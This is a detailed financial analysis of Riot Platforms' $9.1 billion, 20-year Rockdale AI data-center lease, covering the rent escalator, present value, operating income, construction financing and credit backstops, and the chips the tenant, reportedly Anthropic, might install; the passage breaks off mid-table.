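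Les said on the August call that revising a tenant's design means choosing between earlier delivery and features that take longer to provide. Riot says the Rockdale design is final, which removes one of the most common causes of delay unless the tenant reopens it. The tenant might want to, because full delivery is due nearly two years after the announcement, and by then a new generation of AI chips could need more power per rack or a different cooling system. The changes could make the building more useful but would delay its delivery.

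There has been little public news of progress at Rockdale since August, when Riot said it was on schedule for December 2027. Riot reported its third-quarter results on 4 November, but neither NewsBTC nor 品傳媒, in covering them, mentions how far work on the AI building had got or whether AMD had received the 10 megawatts due that month.

Riot's rental income will help show whether it delivered the 10 megawatts to AMD on time. Base rent from its data centers was about $7.7 million in the third quarter, when AMD had 25 megawatts. Riot expected lease revenue to reach an annual rate of $37.8 million by the end of 2026, or about $9.5 million a quarter. If the delivery was on time, rent for the first quarter of 2027 should be close to $9.5 million.

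### What a delay would cost

A delay would first cost Riot rent, because Riot expects the tenant to start paying for the first 96 megawatts when they are delivered. At the lease's average rent, each month of delay would hold back about $19 million for that phase, or about $38 million for the whole building. The actual amounts would be somewhat lower, since the rent starts below its average and rises every year. Riot would also owe interest on its construction debt.

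Whether Riot would lose that rent for good depends on how the lease defines its term. Les said the 20 years run from full deployment in June 2028. If they start when Riot actually finishes, a delay only postpones the income. But Riot's August release gives an end date of June 2048, and if that date is fixed, each month of delay shortens the period in which the tenant pays.

The tenant may also have remedies if Riot is late. Data center leases often give the tenant a rent credit for each day of delay and the right to cancel after a long one. Riot's release mentions neither and describes construction delays only as a general risk. Cancellation would hurt Riot far more than losing a few months' rent, because it would be left with a partly finished building designed for another company.

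## How the rent adds up to $9.1 billion

The $9.1 billion is the sum of 20 years of rent, most of it due after 2035. The first full year's rent is probably about $339 million. The total is not an estimate of what the lease or the building is worth. To an investor who wanted a 7% annual return, the full 20 years of rent would be worth about $4.5 billion in mid-2028, when Riot expects to finish the building.

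Headlines such as The Block's, which called the lease a "$9.1 billion AI deal", make it easy to confuse these amounts.

### Estimating the yearly increase

Riot Platforms expects the rent to average $457 million a year. The rent starts well below that average and ends well above it, because the lease has an escalator, a yearly percentage rise. Riot has not published the rate, and Les told an analyst only that it was in line with "market precedents".

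The rate can be estimated from two totals Riot has published. The first 20 years bring in $9.1 billion, and the two five-year extensions would raise that to $16.1 billion, so the ten extra years are worth $7.0 billion. At a flat rent, they would bring in half as much as the first 20, or about $4.6 billion, so the rest must come from higher rent.

Suppose the rent is R in the first full year and rises by the same rate, g, every year:

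- Years 1 to 20 add up to R × [(1+g)^20 − 1] / g.
- Years 21 to 30 add up to R × (1+g)^20 × [(1+g)^10 − 1] / g.

Dividing the second sum by the first removes R. If x stands for (1+g)^10, the growth in rent over ten years, the result simplifies to:

x² / (x + 1) = 7.0 / 9.1

The solution is x ≈ 1.34, so the rent rises by about 34% every ten years, or 3% a year. At that rate, 20 years of rent add up to 26.87 times the first year's rent. Dividing $9.1 billion by 26.87 gives a first-year rent of about $339 million, which would rise to about $594 million by year 20.

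Other escalators would fit the $9.1 billion, but not the value of the extensions:

| Escalator | First-year rent | Year-20 rent | Ten extension years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $455 million | $455 million | $4.6 billion |
| 2% | $375 million | $546 million | $6.1 billion |
| **3%** | **$339 million** | **$594 million** | **$7.0 billion** |
| 4% | $306 million | $644 million | $8.0 billion |

These are estimates, and they depend on a few assumptions:

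- **The rent keeps rising at the same rate during the extensions.** Some leases reset the rent to the market level when the tenant extends. Riot could not easily have put a figure on the extensions if this one did, but the lease might still include a one-time increase in 2048. In that case, the yearly escalator would be below 3%.
- **All of the $9.1 billion is rent.** Riot calls it "total contract revenue", which could include some service fees.
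- **The 20 years start in June 2028.** Riot expects the first 96 megawatts to start earning rent in December 2027, and Les described the term as "a little longer than 20 years" from that first delivery. Six months of rent on 96 megawatts would be about $85 million. If the $9.1 billion includes it, the first full year's rent would be about $335 million.

Rounding matters little. Riot gives both totals to the nearest $100 million, which leaves room for an escalator between 2.8% and 3.1%.

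Riot's later lease at Corsicana offers a way to check the method. 品傳媒 reports that that lease is worth about $28 billion over 15 years and about $54 billion with ten years of extensions. The same calculation, adjusted for the shorter term, gives an escalator of about 2.7%, or between 2.2% and 3.2% allowing for rounding. Riot may well have used a similar rate in both leases.

If the rent rises 3% a year, Riot would collect about $3.9 billion in the first ten years and $5.2 billion in the second ten. Annual rent would stay below its 20-year average until about 2038. Riot's reported revenue may not show this growth, because US accounting rules normally require a landlord to spread fixed rent increases evenly over the lease. Riot could then report about $457 million of revenue in the first full year while collecting about $118 million less in cash.

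If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a 3% escalator increases the rent's purchasing power by only about half a percent a year. If inflation stays above 3%, the rent falls in real terms, and Riot can't raise it faster before 2048 unless the lease includes some other adjustment.

### What 20 years of rent is worth

A dollar of rent in 2048 is worth much less than a dollar in 2028, because an investor could earn 20 years of returns on the 2028 dollar. Present value accounts for this by reducing each future payment more the longer the investor has to wait for it. The yearly rate of reduction, called the discount rate, is the return the investor would want from an equally risky investment.

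For rent that grows at a steady rate g, with a discount rate r, the present value is:

R / (r − g) × [1 − ((1+g) / (1+r))^20]

With first-year rent of $339 million, a 3% escalator and a 7% discount rate, the first part is about $8.5 billion and the part in brackets is 0.533. Multiplying them values the rent at about $4.5 billion in mid-2028, about half the headline figure. The same rent was worth about $4.0 billion when Riot announced the lease in August 2026, because the building was 22 months from completion.

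The formula treats each year's rent as a single payment at the end of the year. Tenants usually pay monthly, which would raise the value by about 3%.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. The last column of this table shows how much would be left after Riot's running costs, which it puts at 10% to 20% of revenue, and the $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion cost of the building:

| Discount rate | Value of the rent, mid-2028 | Left after running costs and the building |
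|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.4 billion | $2.0–2.8 billion |
| 7% | $4.5 billion | $1.3–2.0 billion |
| 10% | $3.5 billion | $0.5–1.1 billion |

The lease is therefore worth more than the cost of the building at all three rates, provided the tenant pays for the full 20 years. The last column leaves out taxes and major repairs and gives the building no value after 2048. It also slightly understates the cost of construction, because Riot has to spend most of the money before mid-2028.

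An investor would choose the discount rate mainly by how likely the tenant is to keep paying. The rate would be higher for rent from a young AI company with no guarantor than for rent that a financially strong company guarantees. Using 10% instead of 7% lowers the present value of this lease by nearly $1 billion, which helps explain why Riot wants a credit backstop.

Riot's shares jumped after hours on 10 August, adding about $1.8 billion to the company's value. At a 7% discount rate, the lease would have added about $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion at the time. The investors who bought that evening seem to have valued the lease fairly generously, though it was not the only news behind the jump.

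Discounting shrinks the extensions even more. Their $7.0 billion would be worth only about $1.3 billion in mid-2028 at a 7% discount rate, even if the tenant were certain to use both. It is far from certain to, because rent in the first extension year would be about $612 million, or $3.2 million per megawatt, and the tenant will pay that only if it can't get something better for the money. It can leave or bargain for a lower rent if market rents have fallen by 2048, but if they have risen a lot, it can stay at the agreed rent and Riot misses out on the increase.

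### What Riot keeps

Riot Platforms measures its profit from the lease by net operating income, which is rent less the cost of running the property. It expects this income to be 80% to 90% of the revenue, or $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion over 20 years. The average is $365 million to $411 million a year.

The profit left for shareholders is smaller than NOI because Riot still has to pay interest, repay its loans and pay tax, and the building loses value as it ages.

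The margin fits Riot's short experience as a landlord. Riot expects to keep about 80% of its revenue from AMD as NOI, an average of $51 million a year out of $63.6 million. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $4.9 million in rent from the AMD lease and had about $0.8 million in direct costs, for a gross margin of 84%.

The two ends of the range differ by $0.9 billion over 20 years, which is a wide gap for a lease with a final design. At Corsicana, by contrast, Riot expects to keep about 99%, because the tenant takes on nearly all the running costs. The lower margin at Rockdale suggests that Riot's own staff will run more of the building, including equipment such as chillers and generators. The contract's name, "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement", also suggests this.

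In the first full year, 10% to 20% of the rent would be $34 million to $68 million. Property tax alone could use up much of that. A tax of 1.5% of the building's cost, for example, would be about $33 million a year. To keep 80% to 90% of the rent from the start, Riot probably needs a tax abatement or a tenant that covers at least some of the tax. It could also start with a lower margin and improve it over time, since its estimate covers the whole lease.

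### Who pays for the electricity

Riot has not said who will pay the building's electricity bill, which will be large, though its low estimate of running costs suggests that the tenant will.

If the computers used all 191 megawatts around the clock, they would consume about 1.67 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Cooling and electrical losses would raise the building's total to about 2.2 billion, based on the estimate of 253 megawatts of utility power. This table shows the annual bill at the 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour that Riot's mining power cost before credits, and at two higher prices, since the tenant might pay more:

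| Price per kilowatt-hour | Computers only (191 MW) | Whole building (253 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cents | $70 million | $93 million |
| 6 cents | $100 million | $133 million |
| 8 cents | $134 million | $177 million |

In the first year, Riot's margin leaves only $34 million to $68 million for all running costs. That would cover even the cheapest electricity only if the building ran at less than three-quarters of full power, and an AI lab is unlikely to leave more than a quarter of an expensive data center idle for long.

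The AMD lease is weaker evidence. At full power, AMD's capacity would have used roughly $1.9 million of electricity in the second quarter, more than twice Riot's direct costs for the lease, so Riot probably wasn't paying for the electricity out of the rent. But Les says AMD uses the site to test its new Helios computers, and a test lab may draw much less than full power. AMD's lease may also divide costs differently from the AI lab's.

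If the tenant does pay for electricity, 20 years at $93 million a year would add about $1.9 billion to the rent, even if the price never rose. That would bring the total to about $11 billion, not including the chips.

If Riot had to pay for the electricity instead, its average NOI from the lease would fall by about a quarter, and each one-cent rise in the price of electricity would cost it another $22 million a year. Riot's fixed-price power contracts would partly protect it, but only until they expire.

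### The return on the building

Property developers often judge a project by its yield on cost, which is one year's NOI divided by the cost of the building. Les called the return on cost "very strong" but gave no figure for it. The answer depends on which year's NOI one uses:

| | NOI per year | Yield on $2.1–2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 years | $365–411 million | 16–20% |
| First full year (estimate) | $271–305 million | 12–15% |

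The first-year estimate assumes that Riot keeps 80% to 90% of the rent from the start. The average yield is higher because it includes rent from the 2040s, after many years of 3% increases. The first-year yield is better to compare with an interest rate, because Riot has to pay for the building by 2028 and will owe interest from the beginning.

Neither yield measures Riot's return over the whole lease, because the building may be worth little to anyone else by 2048. If Riot paid the entire cost at once in mid-2028 and the building were worth nothing 20 years later, the annual return would be about 13% to 16% before tax and the effects of borrowing. Riot would recover the cost of the building from NOI in about seven years, before interest.

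The AI lab lease has the lowest yield of Riot's three leases. The AMD lease's average net operating income of $51 million on $170.2 million of construction is a 30% yield, and Riot expects about 33% at Corsicana.

Riot still has good reason to prefer the AI lab to AMD as a tenant for most of the space. Power is its scarcest resource at Rockdale, and each megawatt leased to the AI lab brings in about twice as much net operating income as one leased to AMD. The AI lab's lease also runs longer. AMD's has a primary term of 10 years, according to MarketBeat's transcript of Riot's first-quarter call, so Riot will have to renew it or find another tenant about a decade before the AI lab's lease ends.

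### How the rent compares with other leases

On the August call, John Todaro, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, said the lease had "pretty good economics per megawatt". Its average of $2.4 million per megawatt looks high next to other leases, but much of the difference comes from its length, since a 20-year average includes five more years of rent increases than a 15-year one.

For comparison, Hut 8 (2026), another bitcoin miner that now develops AI data centers, reported 949 megawatts of contracted IT capacity on its first two AI campuses, worth about $26.6 billion over the initial lease terms, with average net operating income (NOI) of more than $1.75 billion a year. Dividing the total by the yearly NOI gives about 15, so the leases probably run for about 15 years, with the tenants paying most of the running costs.

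The table gives all amounts per megawatt of critical IT capacity per year. The first-year estimates assume that rent and NOI rise by 3% a year in every lease:

| Lease | Initial term | Average rent | Average NOI | First-year NOI (estimate) | Who pays for the building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab at Rockdale | 20 years | $2.4 million | $1.9–2.2 million | $1.4–1.6 million | Riot |
| AMD at Rockdale | 10 years | $1.3 million | $1.0 million | $0.9 million | Riot, apart from AMD's own equipment |
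| Riot's Corsicana lease | 15 years | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | Mostly the tenant; Riot supplies powered land |
| Hut 8, two campuses | About 15 years (estimate) | $1.9 million (estimate) | Over $1.8 million | $1.5 million | Hut 8, largely with project loans |

After these adjustments, Riot would keep about as much per megawatt in the first year as Hut 8 does, so it seems to have got roughly the going rate. Its main advantage over Hut 8 is about five more years of guaranteed rent, if the tenant can pay it.

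AMD's much lower rent may reflect its simpler building, a weaker market when it signed in January, or Riot's wish to win its first tenant.

The rent at Rockdale looks low next to Corsicana's. Riot expects about the same NOI per megawatt at both sites, but at Corsicana it will put up only $2 million of the roughly $6 million per megawatt that construction costs. Project loans, which the tenant will repay, are due to cover the other $4 million. At Rockdale, Riot is responsible for the full $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, including what it borrows, so it is spending $9 million to $10 million more per megawatt for little or no extra NOI. The tenant may have paid more at Corsicana to get 910 megawatts in one place, or the price of powered sites may have risen between August and November. If prices rose, Riot would have earned more by waiting three months to lease Rockdale, but it couldn't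 have known that in August, and having the Rockdale lease signed may have helped it win the larger one at Corsicana.

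## How the building is paid for, and what the credit backstop does

Riot plans to borrow 80% to 90% of the $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion that the AI building will cost. It began with a $573 million loan from Morgan Stanley, due on 31 December 2026. It intends to replace that with a much larger long-term loan once a financially strong company agrees to backstop the rent. Reports of Riot's third-quarter results, published on 4 November, named neither that company nor a long-term lender.

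### The $573 million interim loan

Riot Platforms (2026) announced the loan along with the lease. The loan is meant to pay for early work until the backstop is ready. Webull's *Is Riot’s US$573 Million Rockdale Expansion Loan Reshaping The Investment Case* describes it as a senior secured delayed-draw term loan, which means that the lender has first claim on the collateral and Riot takes the money in installments as bills come due.

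The borrower is a subsidiary called Riot DC Logistics, according to Simply Wall St's *Why Did Riot Platforms (RIOT) Climb After Its Latest Update?* Lenders often prefer lending to a separate company because this keeps the project's assets apart from the parent's other debts. It can also protect the parent if the project fails, unless the parent has guaranteed the loan.

The $573 million loan is exactly $3 million for each of the 191 megawatts, or about a quarter of the building's expected cost. On the August call, Stephen Byrd, an analyst at Morgan Stanley itself, asked whether the loan would cover Riot's near-term costs. Chung, Riot's finance chief, said it would pay for long-lead equipment immediately but did not say how long the money would last. At the roughly $100 million a month the schedule requires, it would last until late January 2027, slightly after the loan comes due.

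Chung also told Byrd that the loan was "fully secured by the tenant", which is unusual, since a landlord normally borrows against its own property. Chung did not say what the tenant had put up. It could be a guarantee, cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. With any of these, the tenant could lose up to $573 million, plus interest, before it has any computers in the building. It presumably accepted the risk so that Riot could order transformers and chillers without waiting for the backstop.

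If the security is only the lab's own guarantee, Morgan Stanley was willing to rely on the lab's credit for less than five months. The backstop matters for a different decision, whether to lend three times as much for many years.

If Riot has no long-term loan by 31 December, it could ask Morgan Stanley for an extension or repay the loan itself. 品傳媒 puts Riot's cash at the end of September at $748.2 million, of which $79.2 million was restricted. Repaying a fully drawn loan out of the remaining $669 million would leave about $96 million, plus some bitcoin. An extension looks more likely, because the tenant's support protects Morgan Stanley and nobody involved gains from stopping construction.

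Riot's shares fell about 8% in the week to 7 October, closing at $18.54. Faridi (2026), in *Riot Platforms Shares Fall Sharply*, put the approaching due date in the headline but found that no single announcement caused the fall. Market commentary also cited weakness across the sector, so the drop is poor evidence that investors doubted Riot could refinance.

### How a credit backstop works

Riot will repay its long-term loan out of the rent, so a lender has to judge the tenant as carefully as it judges Riot. Many insurers and pension funds lend mainly to borrowers with an investment-grade rating, so a young AI lab without one would face fewer lenders and higher rates. A backstop lets lenders rely on the guarantor's credit instead.

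It typically involves four promises:

1. The tenant promises to pay rent to the landlord.
2. The landlord promises to repay the lender, and pledges the building, the lease and the rent as collateral.
3. The guarantor promises to cover the rent, usually up to a limit, if the tenant does not pay. The landlord passes the benefit of this promise on to the lender.
4. The tenant promises to reimburse the guarantor for anything it has to pay.

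The landlord or lender can call on the guarantor if the tenant misses payments and does not catch up within a grace period, or goes bankrupt and gives up the lease. Depending on the contract, the guarantor then pays the rent as it falls due, pays a lump sum, or takes over the lease and uses the building.

A 20-year lease is not enough for a lender, mainly because the tenant could go bankrupt. US law lets a bankrupt tenant walk away from a lease and, for a lease this long, limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. Early in the Rockdale lease, that would be about $1 billion, roughly half of what Riot intends to borrow. Riot would also have to share whatever the tenant had left with the tenant's other creditors. A guarantor that is not bankrupt generally still owes the full amount it promised.

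A backstop does not protect lenders if Riot finishes late. The tenant owes no rent until Riot delivers the space, so before then the guarantor has no missed payment to cover. Lenders still have to trust Riot and its contractor to finish the building.

In return for its promise, the guarantor may get a fee, shares in the landlord, or the right to take over the building if the tenant leaves. It may also benefit as a supplier if the tenant buys its chips or cloud services. It pays nothing upfront and may never have to pay, but it takes on a large liability for many years.

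### Google's backstops of other miners' leases

Google made this arrangement common among bitcoin miners in 2025. The tenant in each case was Fluidstack, a young company that rents out AI computing.

TeraWulf, a miner with a site in upstate New York, announced in August 2025 that Google would backstop about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares, for about 14% of TeraWulf. Cipher Mining announced a similar deal that September for a site in Texas, with a $1.4 billion backstop and warrants for about 5.4% of the company.

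Hut 8 followed in December with a 15-year lease of its River Bend campus in Louisiana, where Fluidstack will run computers for Anthropic. Google's backstop there covers the lease payments for the whole initial term.

| Landlord | Rent over initial term | Google's backstop | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf (New York) | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion at 7.75% |
| Cipher (Texas) | $3.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion at 7.125% |
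| Hut 8 (River Bend) | $7.0 billion | All lease payments | Part of $7.5 billion for two campuses |

At TeraWulf and Cipher, Google's backstop covered a little under half the rent but matched the amount each company later borrowed, since lenders need protection only for their loans. If Riot's backstop also matches its borrowing, it might cover about $2 billion of the $9.1 billion in rent, and Riot's shareholders would depend on the AI lab for the rest.

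TeraWulf and Cipher also paid more than 7% on their notes, even though Google backed their tenant. The notes did not have investment-grade ratings. Investors still had to worry about construction, and both companies would have to repay or refinance the notes in 2030, long before they had collected all the rent.

Hut 8, by contrast, calls the $7.5 billion it has raised "investment-grade project financing". It raised about $7.9 million per megawatt of contracted capacity, while Riot hopes to borrow $8.8 million to $10.8 million per megawatt at Rockdale. Chung told analysts he was confident of "investment-grade level financing economics". Hut 8's experience makes that plausible, but TeraWulf's and Cipher's suggests that such financing depends on how much the guarantor covers as well as who the guarantor is.

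A guarantor may also want equity in Riot. A 5% stake was worth about $350 million at the October share price. If Riot gave the guarantor warrants for that stake at little or no cost, Riot's shareholders could give up more value than the backstop saved in interest.

### Has Riot completed its backstop?

In August, Chung said the guarantor's checks were "well advanced" and that he expected the process to finish "in the near term", but he declined to discuss the terms or who was involved. He said Riot had several routes to attractive long-term financing "regardless of how the credit support process concludes", which left open the possibility of going ahead without a backstop.

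Nearly four months later, it is still unclear whether Riot has a credit backstop for Rockdale. NewsBTC and 品傳媒's reports on its third-quarter results give no guarantor, amount or completion date for it. Riot's Corsicana lease with the same AI lab suggests that their relationship is still good, but it doesn't show that the Rockdale backstop is in place.

Google is an obvious candidate. It has invested in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and cloud computing, and has already backed a building for it at River Bend. But Riot has said nothing that points to Google in particular, and the backer could be another large technology company or supplier.

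The long-term loan should be easier to spot, because US rules generally require a listed company to report a major new borrowing within four business days.

### What the long-term loan would cost

Riot wants to borrow $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion for the long term. It has not announced an interest rate, but other recent loans give some idea of the range:

- Riot paid 6.15% on a $200 million loan from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Expands AMD Deal to 50 MW* (2026). That loan was unusually safe for the lender, because Riot had pledged bitcoin worth about $341 million at the end of June.
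- Lambda, which rents out AI computing, borrowed $926 million in August 2026 to buy chips for an investment-grade customer. Wilson (2026), in *Lambda Closes $926MM Senior Secured Term Loan B Facility*, gives the rate as three percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in the US. If SOFR were between 3.5% and 4%, Lambda would pay 6.5% to 7%.
- TeraWulf and Cipher paid 7.75% and 7.125% on their notes.

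A rate of about 7% is therefore a reasonable assumption. If Riot repaid the loan in equal annual payments, like a mortgage, each payment would be:

L × r / [1 − (1+r)^−n]

Here L is the amount borrowed, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. For $1.9 billion at 7% over 20 years, the payment is about $179 million a year. The building's estimated NOI is $271 million to $305 million in the first full year, which would leave Riot $92 million to $126 million before tax.

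Lenders look at the ratio of NOI to loan payments, called debt service coverage. They often want it to be at least 1.2 or 1.3, so that the borrower can still pay if income falls short:

| Interest rate | Yearly payment on $1.9 billion | First-year coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $166 million | 1.6–1.8 |
| **7%** | **$179 million** | **1.5–1.7** |
| 7.75% | $190 million | 1.4–1.6 |
| 9% | $208 million | 1.3–1.5 |

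The rent is high enough to support the loan at any of these rates, as long as the tenant pays it. Coverage would also improve each year, because the rent rises while the loan payment stays the same. The backstop's main value is therefore in persuading lenders to lend so much. It would also save Riot about $29 million a year in interest if it cut the rate from 9% to 7%.

The loan may not last 20 years, however. TeraWulf's and Cipher's notes run for about five years, and Riot's might too. If so, Riot would have to refinance most of the debt in the early 2030s, at whatever interest rate was available then.

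Riot will also owe interest before the building is finished. If it borrowed $1.9 billion evenly over the 22 months from the announcement to completion, interest at 7% would come to about $120 million. Riot has not said whether its cost estimate includes this interest.

### Riot's share, and the loan against the AMD building

Whatever the lenders don't provide, Riot has to. On the August call, Riot Platforms put its share at $210 million to $460 million. It then subtracted $180 million that it expected to borrow against the 25 megawatts it had already delivered to AMD:

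| | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the AI building | $2.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Loan-to-cost (share of the cost borrowed) | 90% | 80% |
| Long-term loan | $1.89 billion | $1.84 billion |
| Riot's share | $210 million | $460 million |
| Less the AMD loan | $180 million | $180 million |
| **Cash still needed** | **$30 million** | **$280 million** |
| Total borrowed, including the AMD loan | 99% of the cost | 88% of the cost |

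Chung called this recycling capital. The AMD loan would reduce the amount of its own cash Riot needs, but it is still debt. If Riot used the whole loan for the AI building, it would have borrowed 88% to 99% of the cost, and AMD's rent would be committed to repaying part of that debt.

Riot spent $90 million of its own cash on AMD's first 25 megawatts. It can hope to borrow twice that because lenders would base the loan on the value of the leased building, which depends on the rent. But repaying $180 million over the 10 years of AMD's lease, at 7%, would take about $25.6 million a year, and half of the net operating income Riot expects from AMD's 50 megawatts is about $25.5 million a year. That would leave almost no margin unless AMD renews, so the lenders probably expect a renewal or a later refinancing.

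Riot planned to borrow about $70 million more for AMD's second 25 megawatts, which would leave Riot to pay $12 million of the $81 million cost itself.

Chung expected to complete the AMD financing by the end of September, but 品傳媒 does not mention whether Riot did so in its coverage of the third quarter. Without that financing, Riot would need the full $210 million to $460 million from other sources. If the building cost 10% more and the lenders refused to increase their loan, the $210 million would double.

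### Selling the bitcoin

Riot has raised most of its own money by selling bitcoin. It sold 20,264 coins in the first nine months of 2026 for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $74,000 each, NewsBTC reports. It sold no new shares. It sold 10,599 of the bitcoin in the third quarter and cut its holdings from 11,380 to 2,418, according to Daodu.

Riot could not have sold that many while it still owed Coinbase money. At the end of June, 5,821 of its coins were collateral for the $200 million loan. Even with the 1,637 it mined during the quarter, it had only about 7,200 coins free to sell. 品傳媒 reports that Riot repaid the loan and closed the credit line, which released the pledged coins.

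As Riot sold, bitcoin rose from about $58,500 at the end of June to about $83,600 at the end of September. If Riot sold at the quarter's average price of $70,855, the coins it sold would have been worth about $135 million more at the end of September. Selling was still the safer choice, because Riot had equipment to pay for and delivery dates to meet, and a fall of the same size would have left it short of money for construction.

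Riot can't raise nearly as much this way again. Its remaining coins were worth about $202 million at the end of September. It still mines about 1,600 coins a quarter, but running the machines takes more than half of the revenue from them. In the third quarter, mining a coin cost $39,265 before depreciation, which left Riot about $52 million from mining before head office costs.

### Can Riot pay for everything it has promised?

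Insider Monkey's *Riot (RIOT) Signed a $9.1B Lease, but Can It Fund the Build?*, published in October, reported that Riot had lost $1.32 billion over the previous 12 months. Riot's cost of revenue also exceeded its revenue, for a gross margin of about −28%.

Those losses make Riot look shorter of cash than it is. Its $237 million loss in the second quarter included more than $240 million of items that used no cash that quarter, such as depreciation and the falling value of its bitcoin. Riot made this point in August, when Chung also compared Riot's share of the cost with its $1.2 billion of cash and bitcoin. Riot made a $4 million profit in the third quarter.

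By the end of September, Riot's cash and bitcoin had fallen to $950.2 million, mostly because it repaid Coinbase. That balance is still at least twice Riot's share of the AI building's cost, so Riot can afford Rockdale if it gets the long-term loan.

Corsicana changes the answer. Riot agreed in November to contribute $2 million per megawatt there, or about $1.8 billion for 910 megawatts. With its share of the Rockdale projects, that comes to between $2.0 billion and $2.3 billion. Riot's known resources are smaller:

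| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and bitcoin, end of September 2026 | $950 million |
| AMD loan, if not already included in the cash | $180 million |
| Mining until mid-2028, at the third-quarter rate | $360 million |
| **Total** | **$1.5 billion** |

This leaves a gap of roughly $550 million to $800 million. Money Riot had already spent on Corsicana by September would reduce the gap, and the first rent from that site, due in late 2027, could also help. But the total includes restricted cash and leaves out head office costs, and mining income will shrink as Riot moves power from mining to data centers.

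Riot could borrow the difference, but it already has other debt, including $594 million of notes due in 2030 that it reported at the end of 2025. It could also sell shares, which it avoided in the first nine months of 2026. Raising $500 million at the October price would take about 27 million new shares, increasing the share count by roughly 7%. The August plan relied on bitcoin sales and the AMD loan to avoid selling shares, but it covered a much smaller building program than Riot has now.

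## What Anthropic gets and what it commits to

If Anthropic is the tenant, as Bloomberg reported, it gets a building with enough power and cooling for roughly 88,000 recent AI chips. It still has to supply the chips, which would probably cost about twice as much as the building. The $9.1 billion in rent is about 1% of what Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing. The lease provides no capacity before December 2027.

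### What 191 megawatts can run

Nvidia sells many of its AI processors in complete racks. One recent model, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 processors and draws roughly 140 kilowatts at full load. If Anthropic set aside 10% of the building's IT power for storage, networking and ordinary servers, it would have about 172 megawatts for these racks:

- 172,000 kilowatts ÷ 140 kilowatts per rack = about 1,228 racks
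- 1,228 racks × 72 processors = about 88,000 processors

Nvidia does not publish a price for the rack, and large buyers negotiate their own. This table assumes $3 million to $5 million and compares the total with $2.2 billion, the middle of Riot's estimate for the building:

| Price per rack | Cost of 1,228 racks | Compared with the building |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3.7 billion | 1.7 times |
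| **$4 million** | **$4.9 billion** | **2.2 times** |
| $5 million | $6.1 billion | 2.8 times |

The prices are rough, but the chips would cost less than the building only if a rack cost under $1.8 million, or about $25,000 per processor. Nvidia's H100, a much less powerful processor from 2022, sold for about that much when new. The table also leaves out storage and the network that connects the racks.

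Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom run for five years, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). On that schedule, the building would house four generations of chips during the 20-year lease. At $4.9 billion per generation, the chips would cost about $20 billion, more than twice the rent.

For comparison, SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Rockdale would have about 40% as many, but it could do more than 40% as much computing because Colossus 1 includes H100s and other older processors.

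### Which chips Anthropic might use

Anthropic might not use Nvidia chips in the building. It runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software divides the work among them, which lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google's or Amazon's chips might cost less than Nvidia's for the same amount of power.

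Neither Riot nor Anthropic has announced which chips will go into Rockdale, and there are only weak clues:

- **Google.** Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance about $36 billion of TPUs for Anthropic, for sites reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. But that financing was under way before Riot announced its lease, so the Texas site may be a different one.
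- **AMD.** It is already a tenant at Rockdale, but it uses its space there to test its own computers.
- **A custom chip.** In July 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned rumors that Anthropic might develop one with Samsung for running finished models.

Anthropic may already have decided. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, which would mean ordering between June and December 2026 for the first half of Rockdale. Riot also says the building's design is final, and its engineers would have needed to know roughly how much power and cooling each rack would take.

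Anthropic probably won't have to pay for the chips upfront. In the TPU financing, a separate company borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Leasing would spread the cost of Rockdale's chips over several years, but Anthropic would owe rent on both the chips and the building.

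### Three ways to get computing power

Anthropic can sign a long cloud contract, rent existing computers at short notice, or lease a building and fill it with computers. The table compares one deal of each kind. The Amazon terms come from the investment site inter.capital, the SpaceX terms from the company's stock market prospectus as quoted by Willison (2026), and the TeraWulf terms from the landlord's announcement (TeraWulf, 2026).

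| | Cloud contract | Short-term rental | Building lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Amazon, April 2026 | SpaceX, May 2026 | TeraWulf, July 2026 |
| Cost | More than $100 billion for up to 5,000 megawatts | $1.25 billion a month | About $19 billion for 401 megawatts, without chips |
| Speed | In stages, as Amazon adds capacity | Almost immediate | First capacity in 12 to 18 months |
| Control | Amazon owns and runs the computers | SpaceX owns and runs the computers | Anthropic chooses the computers |
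| Length | 10 years | Three years, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice | 20 years |

#### Cloud contracts

The Amazon deal can't be used to work out what a cloud supplier charges for the site and the chips, because $100 billion is a minimum and 5,000 megawatts is a maximum. Dividing the dollars by the megawatts gives $2 million per megawatt a year, which is less than Riot charges for a building without chips.

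A smaller deal gives a better idea of the price. The cryptocurrency news site Forkast reports that Anthropic will pay Volta Infra $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts in Norway, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. That is about $12.5 million per megawatt a year. The figure is less certain than those for SpaceX and TeraWulf, which published the terms of their deals.

Anthropic could probably run Rockdale for less. This estimate uses the middle price for the racks and assumes that Anthropic pays for them over five years at 7% interest:

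| Cost of running Rockdale | Average per year, first five full years |
|---|---|
| Rent | $360 million |
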